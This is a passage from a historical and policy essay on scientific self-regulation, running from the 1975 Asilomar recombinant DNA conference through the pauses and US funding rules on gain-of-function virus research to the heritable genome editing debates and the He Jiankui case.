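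Berg valued public trust even more than flexible rules, and listed it first among the meeting's achievements in a 2004 essay for the Nobel Prize website. The people who raised the alarm had strong reasons to want to be left alone, and more than a tenth of the participants were journalists, who could report all the quarrels once the meeting ended. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the meeting similarly, as a public performance in which scientists took responsibility by declaring it in front of witnesses.

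The next two years do not fit this claim very well. Cambridge suspended some of the research in 1976, and members of Congress were introducing bills by early 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and J. Benjamin Hurlbut quote him in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, and argue that anything like a consensus took years or even decades to build. Kennedy was a little unfair about the privacy, given the sixteen reporters, but the embargo did keep everyone else from objecting until after the vote. The scientists' candour probably did earn them credit, though it also frightened people, as the alderman in Somerville pointed out in 1980.

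*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) uses the history of the first NIH guidelines to argue that scientists can regulate themselves effectively. The guidelines are an imperfect example because, although scientists wrote most of the text, a federal official issued it after a public hearing and could withhold grants from anyone who ignored it. The history supports only the weaker conclusion that rules can work when scientists draft them and a funder enforces them.

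### Berg's doubts about repeating it

In March 1977, with the bills before Congress, the journalist Jim Lehrer asked Berg on television whether he regretted speaking out. According to Distillations, Berg replied, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," but said he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it again.

By 2004 Berg had no such hesitation about 1975, but he did not think the model would work as well for embryonic stem cells, gene therapy or genetically modified crops. The news of the danger from recombinant DNA was sudden, and the scientists themselves had announced it. They also had a plan, and they finished before a settled opposition could form. Most importantly, the participants wanted the research to continue and did not want other people to write the rules, so they had a reason to compromise. Berg did not see a similar shared interest among people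 with opposed religious or ethical views about embryos. He expected a meeting between them to end in acrimony, and thought only politics and majority rule could produce a decision. He was still sceptical in 2008, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*.

Berg added that the newer disputes often involved economic self-interest. His comparison makes the 1975 discussions sound freer of it than they were, since he knew before the conference that Stanford was seeking a patent.

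Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, gave Michigan Public (2025) a different reason for doubting that such a meeting could happen again. He said that so few people did this work in 1975 that it could be kept more or less under control, whereas the tools are now cheap and widely available. Berg's and Imperiale's explanations would lead to different conclusions about a new technology. If only a dozen laboratories worked on it but had a deep moral disagreement, the case would be hopeless by Berg's explanation, while Imperiale's would give some reason for optimism because the group was small. If thousands of laboratories worked on it and all wanted the same safety rules, Berg's explanation would be the more encouraging one.

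### Was the danger imaginary?

Cobb writes that James Watson, like many others, thought there was no danger and that everyone should get on with their experiments. At the meeting he heckled that nobody could even measure the risks. The second objection does not support the first, because a risk that nobody can measure might be large.

Berg and Singer, two of the organisers, conceded in 1995 that the people who had seen no risk at all now appeared to have been right. Scientists had done millions of experiments without documenting a hazard to public health. By 2004 Berg put the number of experiments at hundreds of millions. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025), Imperiale and Casadevall admire what the meeting achieved but call the fears expressed there "greatly overstated".

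The early part of this record is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers were working behind barriers and with weakened bacteria. The years after 1979 are more informative, because the NIH had relaxed its rules by then and still no epidemic followed. The record is also less informative about the experiments that the organisers thought too dangerous for anyone to do. "Public health" is a narrow test, too. Jesse Gelsinger's death in a gene therapy trial in 1999 does not count against the record, because he was harmed by the treatment he received and not by something that escaped from a laboratory.

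Whether caution was reasonable depends on what people knew at the time. Berg and Singer stress that in the mid-1970s even specialists did not know how cells with foreign genes would behave. Other laboratories were asking for the materials to do tumour-virus experiments, and nobody had tested the results for safety. Researchers put off two types of experiment for seven months, whereas a harmful organism that spread from person to person might have been impossible to recall. Even a small chance of harm was therefore a good enough reason to wait.

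The pause is easy to defend, the severity of the first guidelines is debatable, and the last year and a half of delay in relaxing them looks like a mistake. The conference made little use of reassuring British evidence about the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and the strict rules stayed in force until January 1979, although experts had dismissed the fear of an epidemic strain in June 1977. Scientists who dismiss the whole episode as needless are often objecting to the delay, while its defenders tend to be thinking of the pause.

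### Means and ends

Charles Weiner, a historian of science, made the best-known criticism of the agenda. He wrote, as quoted by Stevens and Newman, that the organisers had excluded ethical issues and possible abuses and concentrated on the safety of the new tools, "on the means, not the ends". He thought scientists had discussed such matters more broadly between the end of the Second World War and the early 1970s.

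The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer was already complaining in 1975, according to the advocacy site Inf'OGM, that the meeting had given no explicit thought to the wider social and ethical implications. He also worried that the research might lead to large-scale engineering of plants and animals, and eventually people. Yi groups Weiner with Hurlbut and Sheldon Krimsky, who had sat on the Cambridge review board, as critics who think the participants treated risk too much as a technical matter and left out its moral and social side.

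The organisers' answer, that time was short and the applications were speculative, is convincing for heritable changes to human beings, which nobody in 1975 was close to making, but weak for manufacturing. Yi describes how Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, proposed in 1969 that bacteria with transplanted genes could make human hormones. Herbert Boyer's work led to the founding in 1976 of Genentech, which set out to do this. People had also been asking the broader questions for years. At MIT, Janet Mertz took a class in which the biologist Ethan Signer discussed therapeutic, eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation. Signer later called for a public discussion of who would decide how to use the technology and on whom.

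One of the four lawyers at the meeting offered a better defence in an op-ed excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), arguing that the conference succeeded only because the organisers had limited the agenda to safety. This is plausible, because the participants could barely agree by Thursday lunchtime on which experiments needed which precautions, and they would not have settled the ethics of altering human beings as well. A narrow agenda is not a sure sign that scientists are protecting themselves, since the Cambridge residents, who had no stake in the experiments, also put the "philosophical issues" aside.

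The organisers did not hand the other questions to anyone, which weakens this defence. Berg said the organisers had accepted that people would deal with those issues as they became pressing. A presidential commission took up human genetic engineering only after religious leaders complained to President Carter in 1980.

Susan Wright, who wrote a history of the early regulation of genetic engineering, calls the conference "an inherently political event" in an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*. She says the organisers designed it to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary safety controls, and therefore had to exclude basic questions about military, industrial and medical uses.

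The dates fit Wright's explanation, since the 1974 letter had already asked the NIH to consider writing guidelines and the agency's committee met the day after the conference closed. Dworkin, who attended, recalls in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978) that chairmen ignored questions about public policy, or ruled them out of order, until the lawyers spoke on Wednesday night. The exception was the remark, which he heard repeatedly, that it was crucial to avoid outside control. But Wright's explanation lacks direct evidence that the organisers dropped these subjects to protect the NIH's plan. An overfull timetable would have produced much the same agenda, and both could have played a part.

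### Has self-regulation bred distrust?

In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is an approach to governing science in which scientists take charge of the risks themselves. In the short run, the public may accept this and leave scientists their autonomy, but in the long run, he writes, the approach "has engendered reactive distrust".

His essay with Jasanoff and Saha gives the most detailed example, genetically modified crops. The scientists of 1975 planned for accidental escapes but did not consider deliberate releases, because they thought they could not reliably assess the risks. When American officials later approved such releases with little public notice, activists had to sue to make them follow existing environmental law. Protesters destroyed research plots, consumers organised boycotts, and the dispute reached the World Trade Organization. Jasanoff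 and colleagues interpret this as citizens reopening the questions that Asilomar had excluded.

The best reply to the claim that the conference's narrow agenda caused distrust comes from Berg. He noted in 2004 that countries that kept modified plants out of their food supply did not ban drugs made with the same techniques. The conference had left out medicine as well as farming, so its narrow agenda should have caused distrust of both. Jasanoff and colleagues accept that medical uses won wider acceptance, but they say people still object to the patents and prices. Thirty-five years after Genentech made insulin in bacteria, some Americans could not afford it. This is a serious complaint, but it concerns how the United States pays for drugs, and a broader discussion in 1975 would hardly have changed that.

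Berg and Singer argued that the trouble over crops arose because regulators judged plants by the method used to make them, even though conventional breeding could introduce more unknown changes. They thought widespread scientific illiteracy kept this policy alive. Jasanoff and colleagues reject the claim about illiteracy, citing studies of technical controversies in which opponents understood the science well enough but had different ideas about how to live with a technology. A meeting that included ecologists and farmers might well have prevented some of the later conflict, but it might also have reached no agreement. Hurlbut is right that distrust followed Asilomar, but nobody can say how much of it the meeting caused, because there is only one case to study.

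### Money and weapons

In *Money and murder*, Cobb calls the secret patent and the Soviet weapons programme the "dark side" of the meeting. Elsewhere he concludes that people need to debate a technology before it is commercialised, because afterwards too much money is at stake to restrict it.

The patent does not seem to have weakened the rules. Stanford even claimed that owning it would help the university enforce safe use of the technique. Yi finds little evidence for this, given that the San Francisco laboratory broke the rules in its race for the insulin gene. Stevens and Newman report a more relevant observation by Krimsky, that scientists typically do not think they are susceptible to the influences that affect public officials. That would explain why a conference so worried about public confidence had no declaration of financial interests, though one would have been easy to arrange.

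Commercial interests did not always lead to weaker rules, however. Scheffler shows that companies around Boston welcomed the local regulation that academics resented, and that towns passed more and more laws on recombinant DNA even as fear of it faded. If Asilomar was meant to help scientists escape regulation, it failed to do so in Massachusetts, though it succeeded in Congress.

On weapons, Cobb's critics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that the organisers relied on. Imperiale and Casadevall defend it alongside Asilomar. It has 188 member states, and they know of no documented case since 1975 in which one state attacked another with a biological agent. But they acknowledge that it has no provisions for verification. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing.

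Cobb is right that the organisers trusted the treaty too much, but it is harder to say what they should have done. Biologists in California could not inspect Soviet laboratories, and the Soviet delegates would surely have denied everything. An open discussion might at least have told the public that the new technique had military uses. By 1978, Dworkin had concluded that governments were the most likely abusers of science and that a meeting of experts had no hope of controlling them.

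### Who ought to decide

More evidence could in principle settle several of these arguments. Biologists have largely settled whether the organisms were dangerous. Historians may yet find out whether the organisers narrowed the agenda to protect the NIH's plan, and comparisons between countries might show what caused the hostility to modified crops. But evidence about safety cannot establish whether biologists had the right to choose an acceptable level of risk for everyone else. Someone could think the Asilomar rules were excellent and still object that other people should have had a vote.

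Dworkin, whose talk about lawsuits had alarmed the participants, compared the conference to a colonial New England town meeting. The participants ate together, slept in shared rooms and badly needed to agree, so they approved what their leaders proposed. He did not think the organisers had behaved immorally. They had slowed their own work, invited their opponents and let in the press, and he doubted that any of them was better off for it.

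He objected to the meeting as an institution. It could not bind anyone, but he thought it would be a serious mistake to give such a meeting legal power, because decisions about science also involve ethics and economics, in which scientists have no special training. At Asilomar, by his count, scientists outnumbered policy experts by about thirty-five to one. The near-unanimous vote also meant less than it seemed to, since the strongest opponents had stayed away. He thought this was sensible, because they could not have won and taking part would have lent their authority to the result. Finally, people who write rules for themselves will always be accused of protecting their own interests, and they cannot disprove the charge even if they are innocent.

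The organisers' best answer is that somebody had to choose the precautions, and hardly anyone else understood the experiments. This is convincing about air filters and weakened bacteria, but less so about how much danger a laboratory's neighbours should have to accept, a question Cambridge gave to its residents. Jasanoff and colleagues want the public to help choose the questions as well, and to keep revisiting them as people gain experience of a technology. Berg and Singer also praised rules that change with experience, but they meant that officials should adjust the precautions as scientists learned more.

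Dworkin's last objection was that the conference came too late. By 1975 the technique existed, scientists were excited about it, and he said the idea of not using it at all never came up. That is slightly too strong. Jonathan Beckwith and his colleagues had asked in their open letter for the moratorium to continue, but the conference did not discuss the letter. Dworkin admitted he could hardly imagine a meeting earlier in a technology's development. He wanted a new institution that could anticipate such problems while there was still a choice, though he did not say what it would look like.

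## 2012 to 2026: pauses in research on dangerous viruses

Dworkin's complaint about timing applies even more strongly to the pause that influenza researchers announced in January 2012. By then two teams had finished the disputed experiments and submitted the results to journals.

Both teams worked on H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Those people had probably caught it from infected birds. The virus did not pass from person to person, but health officials feared that a mutation might allow it to. Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, had each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study how flu spreads among people.

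Officials came to call such work gain-of-function research. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the term properly covers any change that gives an organism new or stronger properties. In policy debates, it usually means experiments that could make a virus more dangerous. Kawaoka argued that the studies would give clues about what H5N1 needed to spread among mammals. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape, or that someone would use the published details to make a weapon.

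### The sixty-day pause

Fouchier had himself alarmed people by calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises it on legitimate research that others could misuse. According to Nature's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012), the government followed the board's advice on 20 December 2011 and asked the two journals to print only the main conclusions. The board could not compel the journals to do so.

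A month later, on 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers published a joint statement, *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012), in *Science* and *Nature*. They agreed to stop, for 60 days, both work on H5N1 that led to viruses more transmissible in mammals and experiments with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They did not offer to hold back the two papers.

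Paul Keim, who chaired the advisory board, had promoted the idea with Fouchier and Kawaoka, and they modeled it partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), a report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota. Fouchier acknowledged that he and his colleagues were worried the government might stop the research. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said. Baltimore had given a similar reason for holding the Asilomar meeting.

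The NIH had paid for both studies. Its director, Francis Collins, and Anthony Fauci, who ran its infectious disease institute, praised the pause and promised that the NIH and other federal agencies would observe it too. A researcher who ignored the statement would therefore have gone against the field's main American funder as well as 39 colleagues.

Fauci explained that the researchers did not want an open-ended moratorium. Adolfo García-Sastre, who had helped to start the initiative, told AFP he hoped 60 days would be "ample time" (*Bird flu researchers agree to 60-day halt*, 2012). Michael Osterholm, who sat on the advisory board and whose university centre publishes CIDRAP's news, welcomed the pause but correctly thought it "overambitious" to expect an international plan so soon.

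In their statement, the influenza researchers wrote of a "perceived fear" that the virus might escape, assured the public that their laboratories were secure, and said they needed to explain the benefits of the work. They were pausing mostly to persuade other people, whereas Berg's committee had asked colleagues in its 1974 letter to wait while scientists found out whether the experiments were dangerous. The end of the influenza pause was harder to define because nobody had said how the researchers would know when they had persuaded people.

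### How the pause ended

The dispute over publication ended first. In March 2012 the advisory board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals published both in full that spring.

The researchers extended their pause so that governments could review the safety conditions. In October, its three main organisers, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that anyone with approval from their government and institution should resume work. On 23 January 2013, 40 scientists declared the moratorium over, but said that nobody should restart in a country that had not yet decided on its conditions for the research (quoted in BioWorld's *Post-discussion, scientists end voluntary avian flu moratorium*, 2013).

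CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) lists the Netherlands and China among the countries the researchers considered ready for the work to resume. They did not consider Japan ready, or the United States, which had paid for the original studies. Fouchier planned to resume his work within weeks, except for the part funded by the NIH, while Kawaoka had to wait. In WFDD's *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research*, a public radio report, Fouchier says the Americans might need another one, two or three years and asks, "So, how long do you want us to wait?" The NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services, issued its funding rules about four weeks later.

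Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible". He said that the World Health Organization (WHO) and the NIH had promised a broad discussion like Asilomar but never held one. According to Ebright, handpicked panellists dominated the smaller meetings they did organise, and the participating scientists and funders had potential conflicts of interest. An editorial in *Nature* was more positive about the year as a whole, but it also expressed regret that nobody had independently analysed the risks and benefits.

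The organisers of Asilomar had also chosen their guests, but those guests had to argue about safety in one room, over a text they would vote on. The influenza researchers and their critics never had to do this. A year later, Osterholm said, "All we have to do is be wrong once." He trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka to work safely but still worried about less careful laboratories that might copy them.

The influenza researchers also ended their pause without a common safety standard like the one Asilomar had produced. In 2012 the Canadian authorities decided that H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently between people had to be handled in level 4 laboratories, the strictest grade. Dutch government advisers were satisfied with an enhanced level 3, as Fouchier and colleagues acknowledged in October. The WHO published guidance on laboratory safety, but each country made its own decision, so the worldwide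 pause ended country by country, with varying precautions.

The American funding rules of February 2013 were the most lasting result. Epstein says they formed the basis of all the later US policies on enhanced viruses. They defined which proposals needed extra scrutiny, set conditions that every such proposal had to meet, and required review above the level of the agency that wanted to fund it. Under the first condition, which Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, researchers could create a virus only if natural evolution might also produce it. If evolution could not, the research itself would be the only likely source of an outbreak.

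### Rival statements and a funding pause

In 2014, some leading US government laboratories reported embarrassing mistakes. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that were supposed to be dead, found vials of smallpox virus that should have been destroyed decades earlier, and contaminated samples of a mild bird flu with H5N1. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to believe that good laboratories never have accidents.

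Scientists responded with two opposing statements, both of which Epstein quotes. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research "can be performed safely and is essential". They added that risk-benefit analyses are hard to get right because experiments often have unexpected results.

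The point about the numbers was reasonable, but it does not show that the work was safe. Watson and Brenner had reached a similar impasse at Asilomar, but they could vote on a compromise, while neither group in 2014 had any way to bind the other.

The US government then acted on its own, and on 17 October 2014 it stopped funding research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. Agency heads could make exceptions for work urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause had no end date, and funding would resume only once the government had a new policy.

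The process took more than three years. The National Academies held two symposia, and a private contractor, Gryphon Scientific, delivered a risk-benefit analysis in April 2016. Ebright and *Nature* had complained in January 2013 that no such analysis existed. Researchers had not produced one during their own pause, which they could end whenever they liked. The funding pause gave both sides a reason to want the analysis finished, but it could not make them agree on the result.

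### Four reviews in seven years

In January 2017 the White House set out how departments should review such research, and in December the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review system that let its funding resume. Reviewers looked at proposals to enhance a pathogen (a disease-causing organism) if the result was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. This test improved on lists of named viruses because it depended on what the experiment would create, not on the starting pathogen. The guidance exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

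A proposal had to involve a pathogen that was a credible source of a future pandemic. There had to be no safer method that would work as well, and the possible benefits had to justify the risks. Klotz and Koblentz, two members of an arms control group's scientific panel, considered the principles reasonable but thought the review process could be stronger.

Reviewers considered only four proposals in about seven years. They approved two after changes, allowed one to go ahead without its riskiest parts, and rejected one. Yet in a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution. Epstein sees two possibilities, that respondents misunderstood the definition or that most of the research was escaping review, and finds neither very reassuring.

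The COVID-19 pandemic made this obscure problem political. The NIH had helped to pay for experiments on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where the pandemic began, and had decided that the experiments were not subject to the funding pause or the later review system. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research, which Fauci denied. Epstein thinks they were using different definitions: Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, and Fauci meant work that required the special review. The NIH says the viruses in that project were too different from the pandemic virus to have produced it. Epstein finds no definitive evidence for either a natural or a laboratory origin.

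The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), more studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had long criticised government policy as too weak, gave it an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that he was disappointed by how little the government would tell the public about the risky research. Epstein objected, more fundamentally, that officials had dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle.

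### Executive Order 14292

Universities had prepared to follow the new policy from 6 May 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025), but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) directed agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, other countries of concern and places with inadequate oversight. It also called for suspending such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose their current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

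In June the NIH told its grant holders which support it would terminate and which it would suspend. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, puts the number of suspended projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. That share is surprising because officials justified the measure by pointing to COVID-19. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it.

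Scientists were divided from the start. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts thought its wording was so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk studies. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, welcomed some of the measures but warned that the order threatened research essential to pandemic preparedness.

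### The policy of July 2026

The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, and they took more than fourteen months. The Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research (United States Government, 2026) is dated 20 July, and the NIH announced it on 28 July. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The prohibition applies to federal funding, and the policy replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

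| Kind of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function: work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could do serious harm to society | Barred |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function: work that could potentially lead to one of those outcomes, and could do serious harm to society | Allowed after an independent board reviews it to make sure it does not fall into the barred category |
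| Life sciences research in a country of concern, or outside the United States by an institution or person of concern | Barred |
| Other research that could threaten health, safety or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work |

The seven outcomes are making a biological agent more harmful; weakening immunity or vaccines against it; helping it resist treatment or avoid detection; making it more stable or easier to spread; changing which hosts or tissues it infects; making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it; and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent. The agent does not have to be capable of causing a pandemic. Research done purely on computers is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern, and the policy does not prohibit developing essential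 medical products.

Under the 2017 system, reviewers could approve a dangerous experiment if its benefits justified the risks. Now a researcher must show how changes to the experiment will keep it out of the barred category. The board's members will come from fields such as microbiology, ethics, law enforcement and national security. Universities must also set up their own review panels, and the government encourages universities to include local residents on them, as Cambridge required in 1977.

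The boundary between barred and reviewable work is unclear enough that two careful reviewers could easily classify the same proposal differently. A "substantial risk" puts an experiment in the barred category, but officials did not define the term. They did define "potential" as a likelihood that experts would consider more than trivial. In a footnote, they ask for possible medical benefits to be weighed against the harm, but do not explain when a benefit would take an experiment out of the barred category.

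*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, as saying that the results could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, said she thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. The exemption for medical products is evidence against that motive, but the policy may still have that effect. A researcher who fails to recognise and report barred work could lose federal funding for five years, which is a strong reason to avoid even permitted work that is close to what is barred.

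In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wants the government to fund safer facilities and training instead.

Privately funded research remains the largest gap. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must report dangerous research funded by other sources, but the ban does not cover that research. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, and officials acknowledge that stopping its research would require a new law.

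The suspended projects did not restart when the policy came out. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension would end once agencies had published their guidance, due in mid-November, and set up the review board, due in mid-October. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the flagged projects as paused.

### When researchers disagree about the danger

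Berg and Imperiale gave different explanations for why Asilomar would be hard to repeat, and the influenza pause helps test both. Imperiale had stressed how few people did the work in 1975. In 2012, few countries had laboratories doing H5N1 transmission studies, and the pause seems to have held for a year, six times as long as its organisers had planned. Berg had stressed the participants' shared wish to find acceptable rules. Fouchier and Ebright lacked that common ground and reached no agreement during the year. A small field may be enough to make a pause hold, but it does not settle what happens afterwards.

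The researchers also decided when the pause would end. They had never accepted that their work was too dangerous to continue, so they saw little reason to wait once they had explained themselves. Critics had not joined the agreement and could not extend it. They would have had some say if the researchers had agreed to wait for an outside risk assessment by people both sides trusted. But that would have been a much bigger concession than a 60-day pause, and the researchers might well have refused.

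The 2014 pause worked through government funding, so it did not need scientists' consent and bound supporters and critics alike. Disagreement remained so strong that participants at the 2025 Asilomar meeting reached no consensus on dangerous pathogens, as Biosafety Now complained. Control by funders also made the rules depend on who held office. The 2024 policy had taken years of consultation and reviews, and a new president set it aside the day before it was due to start. The pandemic did far more to change the politics than the scientists of 2012 did. But most of the people doing the experiments had stopped voluntarily for a year, and they did not use that time to write a standard that later governments could have adopted.

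## 2015 to 2026: meetings and moratorium calls on heritable genome editing

On 24 January 2015, a small group of biologists, lawyers and bioethicists, all from the United States, met in Napa, California, to discuss the genetic engineering of human beings. The workshop's host was an institute led by Jennifer Doudna of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the inventors of the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9. The group included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped organise the Asilomar meeting forty years earlier and, with the other organisers, had kept human genetic engineering off its agenda.

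The method cuts DNA at a place the researcher chooses, and the cell repairs the cut, ideally by copying a corrected sequence the researcher has supplied. Doctors can use it on a patient's blood or liver cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so the change passes to later generations, along with any mistakes.

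The RAC had refused in the 1980s to consider proposals for heritable genetic changes in humans. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, Alexander Capron and two colleagues proposed the wording of the refusal during a lunch break in April 1985. The refusal had little practical effect then, because nobody had a practical way to make such changes. By 2015, researchers had used CRISPR to make heritable changes in mice and monkeys.

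### Two appeals in March 2015

Rumours were circulating that somebody had already edited human embryos. On 12 March, Edward Lanphier, chair of an industry group called the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, and four co-authors published an appeal in *Nature* asking scientists not to modify human embryos at all, even for research. They worried that a public outcry "could hinder a promising area of therapeutic development", according to Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*. Lanphier also ran Sangamo BioSciences, which worked on gene editing in ordinary body cells. Akst's *Call for Germline Editing Moratorium* reports that he said the appeal reflected the views of his whole alliance, which had some 200 members.

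The Napa group published its recommendations in *Science* a week later and asked for much less. It "strongly discouraged" any attempt to use heritable editing in patients, according to *Moral reasons to edit the human genome*, which compares that year's statements, but it wanted open research on the method to continue. It also wanted a larger, international meeting that would include the public. Authors with stakes in gene-editing companies, including Doudna, disclosed them in print, which nobody had done at Asilomar.

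Lanphier's request almost certainly came too late to prevent the first experiments with CRISPR on human embryos, which a Chinese team published that spring. The team used embryos that could not have developed into babies. Lanphier had asked scientists not to do this work, but it did not breach the Napa group's recommendations. The NIH took a position close to Lanphier's and refused to fund any gene editing in embryos, though this had no effect on private or foreign laboratories.

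Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu objected in *Germ-line editing* that many technologies, including in vitro fertilisation, had unpredictable effects on future generations when they were new. This is a good answer to Lanphier's argument about risk, but not to his worry about a backlash, since people might be outraged whether or not the danger was real. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015) argued in *Human Genetic Engineering Demands more than a Moratorium* that a pause called by scientists was not enough.

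### The Washington summit

The US National Academies of Sciences and of Medicine, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences hosted the international meeting in Washington in December 2015. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* reports that more than 3,000 scientists from over 50 countries took part, a figure that presumably includes people who watched online. Baltimore chaired the twelve-member organising committee, which included Berg and Doudna.

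The committee issued its closing statement in its own name, without a participant vote like the one at Asilomar. The statement, printed in Issues in Science and Technology's *On Human Gene Editing*, called any clinical use of heritable editing "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Research on embryos could continue as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy. Baltimore said the committee had chosen not to use the words "ban" or "moratorium", according to Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes*.

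The second condition was new, as the organisers of Asilomar had never suggested that gene splicing should wait for the public's agreement. The committee did not explain how to recognise a consensus, or whether it had to exist in one country or in all of them.

Expert opinion soon became more permissive. In 2017 a US National Academies report recommended allowing clinical trials to prevent severe single-gene disorders, under strict regulation. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research centre, concluded in July 2018 that heritable editing "could be ethically acceptable in some circumstances" (quoted in *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*). The German Ethics Council noticed that experts had moved from forbidding the practice while the risks were unknown to permitting it once the risks were known. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* calls this change subtle but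 important.

### He Jiankui

On 25 November 2018, two days before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, journalists reported that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology, had edited human embryos and that twin girls had been born. He was due to speak at the summit. According to the proceedings, the National Academies' *Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2019), the organisers had invited him because of earlier work and did not know about the pregnancy. They met the evening before the summit and decided to let him speak separately from the other speakers.

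More than 500 people were in the hall or nearby sessions, and 1.8 million viewers watched a Beijing News video stream. He Jiankui began by apologising that the news had leaked before a scientific journal could publish his results. He said his team had practised on mice, monkeys and human embryos in the laboratory, and had then tried to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV infect cells. Another woman was pregnant with an edited embryo.

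Participants objected that nobody had overseen the work properly, that the parents had not given adequate consent, and that there were other ways to prevent HIV infection. Baltimore called the work irresponsible and said it showed "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". In their closing statement, the organisers asked for an independent assessment of the claims.

A panel moderator at the summit observed that all seven jurisdictions represented on her panel, including China, had already prohibited heritable editing for reproduction. But Renzong Qiu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences pointed out that China had no penalties for violating such standards. A court later found He Jiankui guilty of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). China also changed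 its law, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely. He Jiankui has since returned to gene-editing research, without government support.

He Jiankui's case showed how much the 1974 pause had depended on its circumstances. Its signatories had controlled most of the materials, but by 2018 any competent laboratory could use CRISPR. The need to publish had also helped deter breaches in 1974. It did not deter He Jiankui, who intended to publish and seems to have expected credit, and the children had been born by the time his colleagues could condemn him.

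### The 2019 proposal for a moratorium

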